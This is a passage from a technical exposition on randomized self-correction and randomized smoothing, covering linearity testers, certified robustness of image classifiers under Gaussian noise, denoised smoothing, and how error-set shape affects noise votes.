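Since 1 − 6ρ is positive, some r satisfies all the equations, and adding the ones for φ(x) and φ(y) gives φ(x) + φ(y) = φ(x + y).

The theorem requires ρ to be fairly small. The MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* give a counterexample due to Don Coppersmith. Let N be a large multiple of 3, and let P(x) be 0, 1 or −1 when x leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 after division by 3. The check then succeeds 7/9 of the time, but even the closest linear function differs from P on two thirds of the inputs.

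If 600 checks all pass, we can be 95% confident that ρ is below 0.5%. P then agrees with a linear function on at least 99% of inputs, as in the example with 11 trials.

That linear function may still be the wrong one, since a program that always returns 0 passes every check so far. The self-tester also draws random inputs z and checks whether P(z + 1) − P(z) equals f(1), which is 7 in the example and is the only value of f it needs. If P agrees with a linear function g on all but a share μ of inputs, this difference equals g(1) for all but a share 2μ of the values of z. So if the second check succeeds for more than a share 2μ of the values of z, g(1) must equal f(1), and g is f.

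### Queries centred on the input

A noise vote returns a classifier's most common answer on noisy copies of an image x. Like the linear corrector, it queries random points and takes a majority vote, but its queries are centred on x, so their distribution changes with x.

The total variation distance measures how much. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For uniform r, the queries x + r and x′ + r have identical distributions, and the distance is 0. For Gaussian noise around two inputs a distance D apart, it is

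2Φ(D/2σ) − 1.

We can derive this by rotating the axes so that the two inputs differ in only one coordinate, as *Thermalisation for Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems* (2015) does. The set that best separates the two distributions contains all points closer to x than to x′. A noisy copy of x lies in this set unless the noise moves it more than D/2 toward x′, so the probability that it lies in the set is Φ(D/2σ). For a noisy copy of x′, the probability is 1 − Φ(D/2σ), and subtracting gives the formula. When D is small, the result is about 0.4D/σ, which agrees with the approximation in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017).

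| Distance between the inputs | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 0.02σ | 0.008 |
| 0.1σ | 0.04 |
| σ | 0.38 |
| 2σ | 0.68 |
| 4σ | 0.95 |
| 10σ | 0.9999994 |

Photographs that look the same can be more than 10σ apart. With σ = 0.1, brightening a CIFAR-10 photograph by five steps on the 256-step colour scale moves it by about 1.09, or 10.9σ, because the small change adds up over 3,072 values. The noisy copies of the two versions hardly overlap, so a classifier could be right on nearly all copies of one and wrong on nearly all copies of the other. If the errors form a half-space containing 1% of the noisy copies of x, the same half-space can contain 37% of the noisy copies of an input 2σ away and practically all of those of an input 10σ away.

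The noise error rate at a chosen x can therefore be high even when the average is low. If a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies, averaged over many photographs, it may be wrong on every noisy copy of one photograph in 100. At most 2% of the photographs can have a noise error rate of 50% or more, but an attacker can pick one of those. Such a concentration of errors is impossible with uniform queries, and real networks may be far from it, since the errors that Ford and colleagues measured in noise were spread over many images.

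The noise vote's identity is the assumption that a noisy copy has the same label as the original, which fails for images close to the true boundary between two classes. The assumption also can't hold everywhere if each query has the same distribution for every x, because f would then have to be constant. The linear corrector avoids this problem because it gets f(x) from the difference between its two answers, not from either one alone. On the concentric spheres, a random rotation of x has the same label as x and is almost independent of x, since its distribution depends only on which sphere x is on.

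Measuring the noise error rate at x requires the correct label of x, which is what the corrector is meant to find. Agreement among the noisy copies is not enough, since a classifier that labels everything "cat" gives every copy the same label, just as a program that always returns 0 passes the linearity check. The self-tester's second check catches that program because one known value determines a whole linear function. This check does not carry over to photographs, because the label of one does not determine the labels of the others.

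### Correctors over the real numbers

The same difficulty arises for linear functions of real numbers, because no uniform distribution covers all of n-dimensional space. In *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n*, Fleming and Yoshida (2019) draw z from a Gaussian centred on the origin with σ = 1 and compute P(x − z) + P(z). The query z has the right distribution, but x − z is centred on x, so for a distant x it falls where P's error rate could be anything.

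Their remedy is to shrink x first. They divide x by a whole number k that is large enough to bring it within 1/50 of the origin, and compute

k · (P(x/k − z) + P(z)).

For a linear function, this equals k · f(x/k) = f(x). Two Gaussians with standard deviation σ whose centres are 0.02σ apart have a total variation distance of 0.008. If P is wrong with probability μ on Gaussian inputs centred on the origin, each trial is wrong with probability at most 2μ + 0.008, for every x and any pattern of errors. When μ is 1%, this bound is 2.8%.

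The remedy depends on a scaling rule that doesn't hold for photographs. Dividing a photograph's pixel values by a large number produces a black image, and multiplying cannot recover the photograph's label.

Shrinking also magnifies small inaccuracies. For an input of length √3,072 ≈ 55.4, k must be 2,772, so if each answer of P is off by 0.001, the corrected value can be off by about 5.5.

For polynomials of degree d, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022), in *Low Degree Testing over the Reals*, use values of P at x + z, x + 2z and so on up to x + (d + 1)z. When d = 1, the rule is f(x) = 2f(x + z) − f(x + 2z), and when d = 2 it is

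f(x) = 3f(x + z) − 3f(x + 2z) + f(x + 3z).

They apply the rule only when x is in a small ball around the origin, and take the majority over many draws of z. For an x outside the ball, they compute corrected values at d + 1 points inside it and extend the polynomial outward. If P's answers are only approximate, they use the median instead of the majority. The loss of accuracy can be enormous, because the gap between the inaccuracy their tester must accept and the inaccuracy it must reject grows exponentially with a power of n. For a fixed degree, the number of digits in P's answers must therefore grow like a power of n.

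Their method, like that of Fleming and Yoshida, includes a self-tester, and for a fixed degree the number of queries does not depend on n. This relies on being able to choose the queries, because Fleming and Yoshida prove that a tester given P's values only at randomly drawn points needs a number of points proportional to n, even for linear functions.

Arora, Kelman and Meir later reduced the number of queries to the smallest possible order by letting the corrector make occasional mistakes during testing. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) extends the approach to linear functions that depend on only a few coordinates and to polynomials with few terms. Its queries still come from a Gaussian centred on the origin.

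### Searching for identities by machine

For decades, researchers found random self-reductions by hand. In the 2026 version of *Learning Randomized Reductions*, Ferhat Erata and co-authors describe Bitween, a program that searches for them. Bitween runs a given program at random points such as x, r, x + r and x − r, and multiplies the results in many combinations. It then looks for a short equation that these products satisfy, using a form of linear regression that discards unnecessary terms. Finally, it rounds the coefficients to simple fractions and checks the equation with computer algebra.

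With 15 random samples, Bitween found what may be the first known reduction for the sigmoid, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function common in neural networks:

s(x) = s(x + r)(s(r) − 1) / (2s(x + r)s(r) − s(x + r) − s(r)).

The formula is easier to understand in terms of the odds s/(1 − s), which equal eˣ. Dividing the odds at x + r by the odds at r gives the odds at x.

On a set of 80 mathematical functions, the regression method found reductions for 43. When a language model (Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025) proposed new kinds of queries and used Bitween to test them, the number rose to 64. Without these tools, the same model found reductions for about 51. One of the new identities, for f(x) = e^(x²), is f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)), which could not have been found using only sums and differences of the inputs.

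These identities give a corrector only one of the three properties it needs. The definition in *Learning Randomized Reductions* requires every query to be uniform over the inputs, but the experiments draw a real number r from −10 to 10, and adding x shifts that range. For x = 5, the total variation distance between the distributions of r and x + r is 0.25.

Precision is also a problem here. For x = 0 and r = 10, s(x + r) is about 0.99995, which is so close to 1 that an error of 0.00001 moves the recovered answer from 0.5 to 0.56.

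The 80 functions include several that neural networks use as components, but no trained classifier. Bitween searches only equations of low degree, so it can miss a reduction that exists. For photograph classifiers, though, nobody knows an exact equation that gives the label of one photograph from the labels of unrelated random ones.

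## A majority vote over noisy copies of an image

The noise vote returns the base model's most common answer on noisy copies of an input x. It has no exact identity to rely on, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how far an attacker must move x before the result can change, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

Let f be the base model and z a vector of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vote g(x) is the label c for which P(f(x + z) = c) is largest. Lécuyer and co-authors had already proposed this vote as a defence with a provable guarantee, and another group had strengthened the guarantee, but both guarantees understated how robust the vote is. Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

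### Predicting and certifying

For a neural network, nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their prediction procedure returns a label or abstains:

1. Draw m noisy copies of x and run the base model on each.
2. Count the labels and take the two most common.
3. Work out how often a fair coin would split those two counts at least this unevenly. If the probability is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise abstain.

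The chance that this procedure returns a label other than g(x) is at most α. If α = 0.001 and 100 noisy copies are split between two labels, the procedure returns a label only if at least 67 copies receive it, and otherwise abstains.

The certification procedure also returns a radius:

1. Draw a small sample, usually 100 noisy copies, and guess that its most common label is g(x).
2. Draw a much larger fresh sample, usually 100,000 copies, and count how many get the guessed label.
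3. From that count, compute a lower limit p on the true share of noisy copies with this label. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". At 99.9% confidence, p is about 98.9%, and the certified radius is 2.29σ, or 0.57 when σ = 0.25. The vote is then "cat" for every image within 0.57 of x, even if the base model mislabels many of them.

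The defender sees only the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate is still useful because distance is symmetric. If the altered image has certified radius R and the clean original is less than R away, the majority vote gives both the same label.

A vote can have a large certified radius and still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels everything "cat" has the largest possible radius on every image. Researchers therefore report the certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images for which the vote is correct and the certified radius is larger than r.

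### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and at least a share p of the noisy copies of x get label A, with p above one half. An attacker moves x by a vector δ. We want to know how small the share of A can be among noisy copies of x + δ, given only that it was at least p among those of x.

For any point y, compare how likely the noise is to land there from the new centre and from the old one. The ratio of the two densities is

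exp[(2δ·(y − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²)].

This ratio depends only on how far y lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The region labelled A therefore loses the most from the move when it consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These points form a half-space, containing everything up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For A to have share p around x, the boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

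No other region with share p around x has a smaller share around x + δ than the half-space. Any such region replaces some points of the half-space with points beyond the boundary that have the same total probability around x. Every added point has a higher ratio than every point removed, so the region's share around x + δ is at least as large as the half-space's. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

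Moving the centre a distance ‖δ‖ toward the boundary leaves the half-space with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so no move shorter than that can change the vote. If the region labelled A is this half-space, any longer move in the direction of δ changes the vote, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

With more than two labels, the same argument gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower limit on the share of the leading label and p_B an upper limit on the share of any other. The procedure above sets p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A) again. Cohen and colleagues found that this reduces the radius only a little, because most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up.

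### One distance with two meanings

Suppose the vote is right, and let μ be the noise error rate at x. If μ is known exactly, then p = 1 − μ, and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The same expression appeared earlier as a limit on how far typical noisy copies are from an error. So −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is both

- an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy copy of x to the base model's nearest error, and
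- a lower limit on the distance from x to the nearest input where the vote changes.

It may seem odd that one number can show both that errors are close and that the vote is safe. Both limits come from comparing the error set E with a half-space that has the same error rate. For a move of length t,

error rate after the move ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ) ≤ share of the original noisy copies within t of an error.

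The middle term is the value for a half-space. The left inequality follows from the Neyman–Pearson argument again. For a given μ, moving x raises the error rate most when the error set is a half-space and x moves straight toward it. The right inequality is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. At t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the middle term is one half. Moving x by up to that distance therefore cannot make errors the majority among its noisy copies, and at least half of the noisy copies of the original x have an error within that distance.

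With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the distance is 0.23. An attacker who moves x by 0.2 can raise the error rate to at most 37%, so the vote stays correct. If the attacker could wait until the noise was drawn and then move each noisy copy separately, changes of 0.23 would turn at least half of the copies into errors. The vote is safe because the attacker must choose a single change before the corrector draws the noise, and that change shifts every copy in the same direction. The corrector for linear functions needed a similar assumption.

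The vote does not always improve on the base model. For a two-label linear classifier, Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote equals the base model's answer at every input, and that the certified radius is the true distance to the decision boundary. Whether the vote corrects any errors depends on the shape of the error set.

### Training on noise, and the results of 2019

The theorem assumes nothing about the base model, but the certificate is useless if the model can't recognize noisy images. On an ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, which puts noisy copies far from the clean photographs used in ordinary training. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each base model on images with the same level of noise that the vote would use.

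They also explain why training on noisy images should work. The aim is to raise the probability that the model labels a noisy copy correctly. The logarithm of that probability is approximately the logarithm of the model's average confidence in the right label over the noise. Ordinary training on noisy images increases the average of the logarithm of the confidence, which can't be larger than the logarithm of the average.

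On ImageNet, with 100,000 noisy copies for each of 500 test images, the results were:

| σ | Accuracy of the vote | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

(A summary table in the paper attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5, but the full results show that it belongs to σ = 1.)

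Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the base model less accurate. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 made it possible to certify changes of length 3, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44%. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy was 61% at radius 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0.

These radii are small. A change of length 1.0 can move a single value from 0 to 255 on the usual colour scale, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, it shifts each value by less than one step. Still, no other method with a proof had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time.

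### The cost of certainty

The zeros in the table come from a limit on sampling. Even if all m noisy copies get the same label, the true share could be slightly below 100%. The best lower limit is α^(1/m), so the radius can be at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/m)). At 99.9% confidence this gives:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
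| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the largest radius that can be certified than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, no radius above 1.91 can be certified, which is why the certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is zero.

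Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster, because 100 copies are usually enough, and processing them took 0.15 seconds. With σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of the test images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because the full vote misclassifies most of the images that the procedure abstained on with 100 copies.

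An attacker can also try to make the prediction procedure abstain. A change slightly shorter than the true radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the procedure will then often give no answer. Preventing this would require a stricter certificate that guarantees a clear lead within the radius, not just a majority.

Sutton and colleagues make a more basic objection to all such uses of random noise. They argue that near a flat boundary in high dimensions, it could take exponentially many samples to see even one error.

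This is true of detecting the base model's nearby errors, but the vote can certify a radius without detecting them. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is at distance d from a flat boundary and the noise has length 5d. Then σ is about 0.09d, and all 100,000 noisy copies will agree. The certified radius is 3.81σ, or 0.34d. The certificate is correct even though no sample came near an error, because it covers only about a third of the distance to the boundary.

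More noise closes most of the gap. If σ is 0.43d, the noise is 24 times as long as d and about 1% of the noisy copies are errors. The same 100,000 samples then certify a radius of about 0.98d. The number of samples needed depends on the ratio of the radius to σ, not on the dimension.

The objection does point to a real problem, but the problem is lost accuracy rather than the number of samples. To certify a radius R, σ has to be at least about R/4, so the noise has length at least about R√n/4. The base model has to classify images with that much noise added, and the ImageNet table shows how much accuracy it loses.

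### Changes limited per pixel

Many studies of attacks limit the change to each colour value instead of the total length of the change. If every value may change by up to ε, the total length can reach ε√n, so a certificate with radius R covers changes of only up to ε = R/√n per value. On ImageNet, a radius of 1.0 corresponds to about two thirds of one step on the 256-step colour scale. The usual test allows four steps per value, which can add up to a length of 6.1. Certifying that radius would require σ of at least 1.6, even if all 100,000 samples agreed.

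A better proof for Gaussian noise can't remove this limit. The worst-case half-space may face the direction in which every value changes by the same amount, and then a change of just over R/√n per value flips the vote. Other kinds of noise have helped only a little. According to *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), five papers from 2020 and 2021 proved that this shrinking radius is an intrinsic barrier for the standard method.

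Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that high dimension need not be so harmful, because larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image is twice as wide and tall, averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise, so the base model can tolerate twice as much noise as on the smaller image, and the certified radius doubles. Since √n also doubles, the permitted change per value stays the same. This helps only to the extent that the extra pixels repeat what their neighbours show.

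Li and colleagues try to get past the barrier by also measuring how often the base model is right under a second noise distribution, limited to shorter noise vectors. The worst case in the usual proof is a half-space of errors, which would cause some mistakes under the second distribution too. If the model makes fewer mistakes than that, this worst case is impossible and the certified radius can be larger.

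They prove that the radius can grow like √n if the base model makes essentially no errors on a fixed share of the shortest noise vectors. Under this condition, the radius is at least 0.02σ√n when the noise is a modified Gaussian and n is sufficiently large. If ImageNet's n = 150,528 is large enough, this lower bound is 7.8σ.

The condition is very demanding because, in high dimensions, even the shortest 1% of noise vectors are almost σ√n long. The model must therefore have essentially no errors in a ball nearly as wide as the noise shell. The errors that Ford and colleagues found close to clean photographs would violate the condition if they fill any volume. Li and colleagues report evidence that a well-trained ImageNet model may meet it on many images, but a check by sampling would miss very rare errors. The certificates of Li and colleagues don't depend on the condition, because they use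 only the measured shares with an allowance for sampling error. With 100,000 samples, these certificates were larger than the standard ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Training a classifier on heavy noise takes a lot of compute and makes it less accurate. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the alternative of putting a program that removes noise in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem makes no assumptions about the base model, so the certificate remains valid when the program and classifier together are treated as the base model.

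*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Diffusion models are very good at this because they generate images by removing noise step by step. The method picks the step whose noise level matches σ and removes all the noise at once, because many small steps take longer and let mistakes build up. With an off-the-shelf diffusion model and classifier, and no further training, it certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, which was 14 percentage points above the previous best result by any method.

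The denoiser estimates which part of a noisy image is noise. Its errors remain in the denoised image and grow with σ. At high noise levels, the result may even show a different object. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify such images and excludes them when fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images.

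Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, look for the difficult cases instead. They use a gradient search to find noise that makes the denoised picture especially misleading, then train the classifier on those pictures. They compared their method on ImageNet with the 2022 method, using a classifier fine-tuned on randomly chosen denoised images:

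| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser, random fine-tuning | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The last two columns come from 100 test images, so each figure could be off by about 9 points. The progress since 2019 is much larger than that, but the newest method's advantage over random fine-tuning is less certain. The vote was right on 79% of unaltered images at σ = 0.5 and 68% at σ = 1, compared with 57% and 44% in 2019.

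Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image. At σ = 1, an image counts as certified at the largest radius, 3.0, only if at most three of those copies get a different label.

On CIFAR-10, their method certified 62.8% of images at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. The best adversarially trained classifier in Bunzel's comparison kept 87.3% accuracy when AutoAttack could make changes of length 0.5, but that figure is not proven, and a better attack might lower it. The certified 62.8% may understate the method's accuracy under attack, because the certificate assumes the worst case, a half-space, and the vote can be much more robust than that.

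*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that replacing a single answer with a vote of five inside the base model raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images. On easy images, where most of the answers are right, the extra vote makes the right answer even more frequent, which increases the certified radius.

### Choosing the noise for each image

Some images keep their label under heavy noise and others lose it under light noise, so a single σ suits few of them well. Choosing the best σ for each image would invalidate the proof, because an attacker's change to the image could also change the choice of σ.

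Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is the same for all inputs within the certified radius. To guarantee this, they use a second noise vote, in which a separate network picks σ from a short list. That vote has its own certified radius, within which the choice of σ can't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two votes' radii, and the chance of a false certificate is at most the sum of the chances of one from each vote.

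The extra vote adds about 60% to the computation needed for a prediction. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 15.6% higher at radius 0.5 and 20.0% higher at radius 0.75 than with earlier methods for choosing σ per image. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to 60%.

### Cautious votes and cheaper certificates

The vote can use a threshold other than one half. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, study safety filters that flag an input as unsafe when the share p of "unsafe" answers exceeds a threshold τ well below one half. The certified radius of a flagged input is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). If 90% of the noisy copies look unsafe, a majority rule gives a radius of 1.28σ, while a threshold of 10% gives 2.56σ. A lower threshold makes it harder for an attacker to get an unsafe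 image past the filter, but it also causes more false alarms.

Delattre and colleagues also certify inputs that combine a picture with text, where an attacker may change both. They show that separate certificates for the picture and the text can't simply be combined, because a change to the picture and a change to the text, each within its limit, can together flip the answer.

For large models, the number of runs is a serious obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number at tens or hundreds of thousands per input. The remedies listed in *RRISE* (2026) include using fewer samples on easy images and reusing results from related classifiers. Researchers have also trained a separate model to predict the vote counts, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that this method is faster but has no formal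 guarantee.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a quick check that gives a weaker guarantee. The check can be, for instance, whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled images, so that on average at most 5% of future inputs pass the check even though an attacker has flipped their label.

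They tested this on ImageNet at radius 0.14 with σ = 0.5. The ordinary noise vote certified 70% of the images with 2,000 runs each. The quick check approved 56% with 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label. When they ran the full certificate only on images that failed the check, they approved 72% overall with an average of 829 runs per image. The radius is small, so certifying it requires only about 61% of the noisy copies to agree.

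The 5% limit is an average over randomly drawn images, and it holds however an attacker alters them. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it doesn't hold for every image or group of images. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could pick ones on which the quick check fails, whereas the ordinary certificate covers each image separately.

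## What a noise vote repairs: the shape of the error set

The certified radius at x depends only on the noise error rate there, but the number of errors that a noise vote repairs also depends on how the errors are arranged. The error sets compared here all have a noise error rate of 1% at x, with n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1. The results are calculated from the definitions, not measured. All errors get the same wrong label, so the vote is wrong wherever more than half of the noisy copies are errors.

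### Four shapes with the same noise error rate

When the error set is a half-space, the nearest error is 0.23 from x. Cohen and colleagues proved that voting leaves a linear classifier's answers unchanged, so the vote repairs no errors here and its nearest error is also 0.23 from x.

**Scattered cells.** In this example, the space is divided into cubes 0.1 wide, and each cube is an error with probability 1%, independently of the others. The cube that contains x shares a face with 6,144 others, about 61 of which are errors. The nearest of these is typically only about 0.0016 from x, so the base model errs very close to x.

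The vote removes all of these errors. Noise spreads the copies over so many cubes that no cube receives more than a 10⁻¹²⁸⁰ share of them. Around any given point, the share of copies that land in error cubes therefore equals 1% to hundreds of decimal places. An attacker can choose among an enormous number of images, but the chance that the vote is wrong at even one of them is negligible.

**A distant shell.** Here the errors are all the points more than 5.71 from x, so the base model is right everywhere within that distance. If an attacker moves x by a vector δ, the squared distance from x to a noisy copy of the new point is typically about ‖δ‖² + nσ², because noise in high dimensions is nearly at right angles to δ. The vote fails once this exceeds the squared radius of the shell, which is 32.57 before rounding. Since nσ² = 30.72, this happens at

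‖δ‖ ≈ √(32.57 − 30.72) ≈ 1.36.

The vote moves the first error from 5.71 in to 1.36.

**A thin layer.** Suppose the errors fill the space between two parallel flat surfaces 0.1 apart. For a noise error rate of 1%, the layer has to start 0.231 from x, almost exactly where the half-space starts. But even at the middle of the layer, only 38% of the noisy copies are errors, so the vote is right everywhere. The same is true for any layer thinner than about 0.135.

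| Error set | First error of the base model | First error of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Layer 0.1 thick | 0.231 | none |
| Scattered cells | 0.0016 | none |
| Distant shell | 5.71 | 1.36 |

The noise error rate determines the certified radius, which is 0.233 in all four cases. How much the vote repairs depends on the shape of the error set, and it repairs less the closer the errors come to filling a half-space. The half-space is the only case in which the vote fails just beyond the certified radius.

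The distances that Ford and colleagues measured can't alone show how much a vote would help with photographs. They found errors about as far from clean images as the half-space rule predicts, which is discouraging, but the thin layer fits that rule almost as well as the half-space does, and the vote repairs the layer completely. Measuring the noise error rate at the nearest error would be a more direct test. The rate would be 50% for a half-space, 34% for the layer and 1% for the scattered cells.

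Cohen and colleagues did a related test on their ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For images that the vote classified correctly with a certified radius R, they used a gradient search to look for alterations that changed the vote. The search succeeded within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. If the errors around each image filled a half-space and R were the exact radius, every image would have had an error just beyond R.

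So the votes may be considerably more robust than their certificates, but the evidence is weak. The search may have missed many errors, because it took only 20 steps, estimated each gradient from 1,000 noisy copies, and maximized a loss that only approximates the attacker's goal. Sampling also makes R smaller than the radius that the true vote shares would give, so a vote can stay correct beyond R even when the error set is a half-space.

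### When voting adds errors

The distant shell is an example of a more general problem. If the region where the base model gives some label is a ball of radius r, the vote shrinks it to a ball of radius about √(r² − nσ²) in high dimensions. If the noise is longer than r, the vote never returns that label.

It can also happen in two dimensions. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) describes two classes that fill separate discs of radius 1. The base model gives the first label inside the first disc and the second label everywhere else, so it makes no errors on the data. With enough noise, most noisy copies of even the first disc's center fall outside that disc. The vote then gives every point the second label, and its error rate is one half. The paper shows that σ = 1.48 is enough, but by direct calculation any σ above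 0.85 is enough.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that bounded regions shrink in this way and argue that the shrinking harms some classes more than others. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and measured the vote's accuracy separately for each class:

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 |
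| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 |

The last column counts a misclassified image as having radius zero. Beyond a certain noise level, the extra mistakes outweigh the larger radii on the images the vote still gets right. Accuracy was especially low for cats, at about 22% with σ = 1, compared with 68% for ships.

The effect was much stronger in a network trained without noise. That network correctly classified at least 78% of the clean images in every class, but with σ = 0.25 the vote misclassified every image in at least eight of the ten classes.

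These results show that a vote can do serious harm, but not that the shape of the error set is the main cause. Where the vote is wrong on a clean image, the correct label is no longer the most common prediction among its noisy copies, perhaps because some classes are harder to recognize in noise. In the shell example, by contrast, the vote creates new errors near an image whose noise error rate is only 1%.

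### A noise vote on the concentric spheres

A formula gives the errors on the concentric spheres, so we can calculate what a vote would do. The quadratic network classifies a point as "outer sphere" when v = α₁x₁² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀² is above 1, so points on the inner sphere with v > 1 are errors. Gilmer and colleagues note that the network can be extremely accurate if the mean coefficient a is about (1 + 1/1.69)/2 ≈ 0.796 and the coefficients do not vary too much. They did not try a vote, so the results below are again calculations from the definitions.

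Gaussian noise adds σ² to each x_i² on average, for a total of s = σ²n, so the noise has length about √s. The network's value for a noisy copy is then about v + s·a. The network classifies a typical point on the inner sphere correctly, with v ≈ 0.796, but noise with s above 0.26 raises the value above 1. The noisy copies are longer than the original, so the network classifies them as points on the outer sphere. Noise half as long as the inner sphere's radius is enough to make the vote wrong on almost the whole inner sphere.

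To avoid this, the corrector can rescale each noisy copy to the original length of x. This divides the value by about 1 + s, which gives

(v + s·a)/(1 + s).

The result is a weighted average of the value at x and the mean coefficient. Single copies vary around it, with about half on each side, so the vote is right when the formula gives less than 1. Solving for s gives

s > (v − 1)/(1 − a).

| Value v at the error | Needed s | Needed noise length |
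|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1.1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 2.45 | 1.57 |

Errors just past the boundary need little noise, but an error with v = 1.5 needs noise longer than the radius of the sphere.

The vote also moves the remaining errors farther away. In the earlier example, where 250 coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5, a typical point on the inner sphere is 0.36 from the base model's nearest error. Voting with noise of length 0.5 and then rescaling increases this distance to about 0.49. With noise longer than about 0.71, no errors remain on the inner sphere, because no point there has a value above 1.1.

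As s grows, the weight on v shrinks toward zero, so the rescaled copy points in an almost random direction. For any x, its value is then close to a. Here the noise vote works better the less its queries depend on x, which suggests removing the dependence altogether.

### Random rotations instead of noise

A random rotation about the origin moves x to a uniformly random point on its own sphere in one step. The length of x doesn't change, so the label stays the same. The corrector queries the base model at several random rotations of x and returns the most common answer.

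If the base model errs on 1% of the inner sphere, each query errs with probability exactly 1% for every x on that sphere, including any x that an attacker has found by searching. With 11 independent rotations, the vote is wrong only if at least six queries err, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. This holds however the base model's errors are arranged.

This is almost a random self-reduction, except that the query's distribution still depends on which sphere x is on. The base model must therefore have a low error rate on each sphere separately. A model that always answers "inner sphere" is right on half of the data, but rotating its inputs would repair none of its errors on the outer sphere.

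An attacker can also move x off its sphere, to a length where the base model's error rate is unknown. For the quadratic network, the value at a random point of length r is close to a·r², so the corrected network changes its answer at r = 1/√0.796 ≈ 1.12. The vote has turned the badly stretched ellipsoid into a sphere. A change now has to be about 0.12 long to cause an error on the inner sphere, and about 0.18 on the outer one. The best possible classifier withstands changes of up to 0.15 on both.

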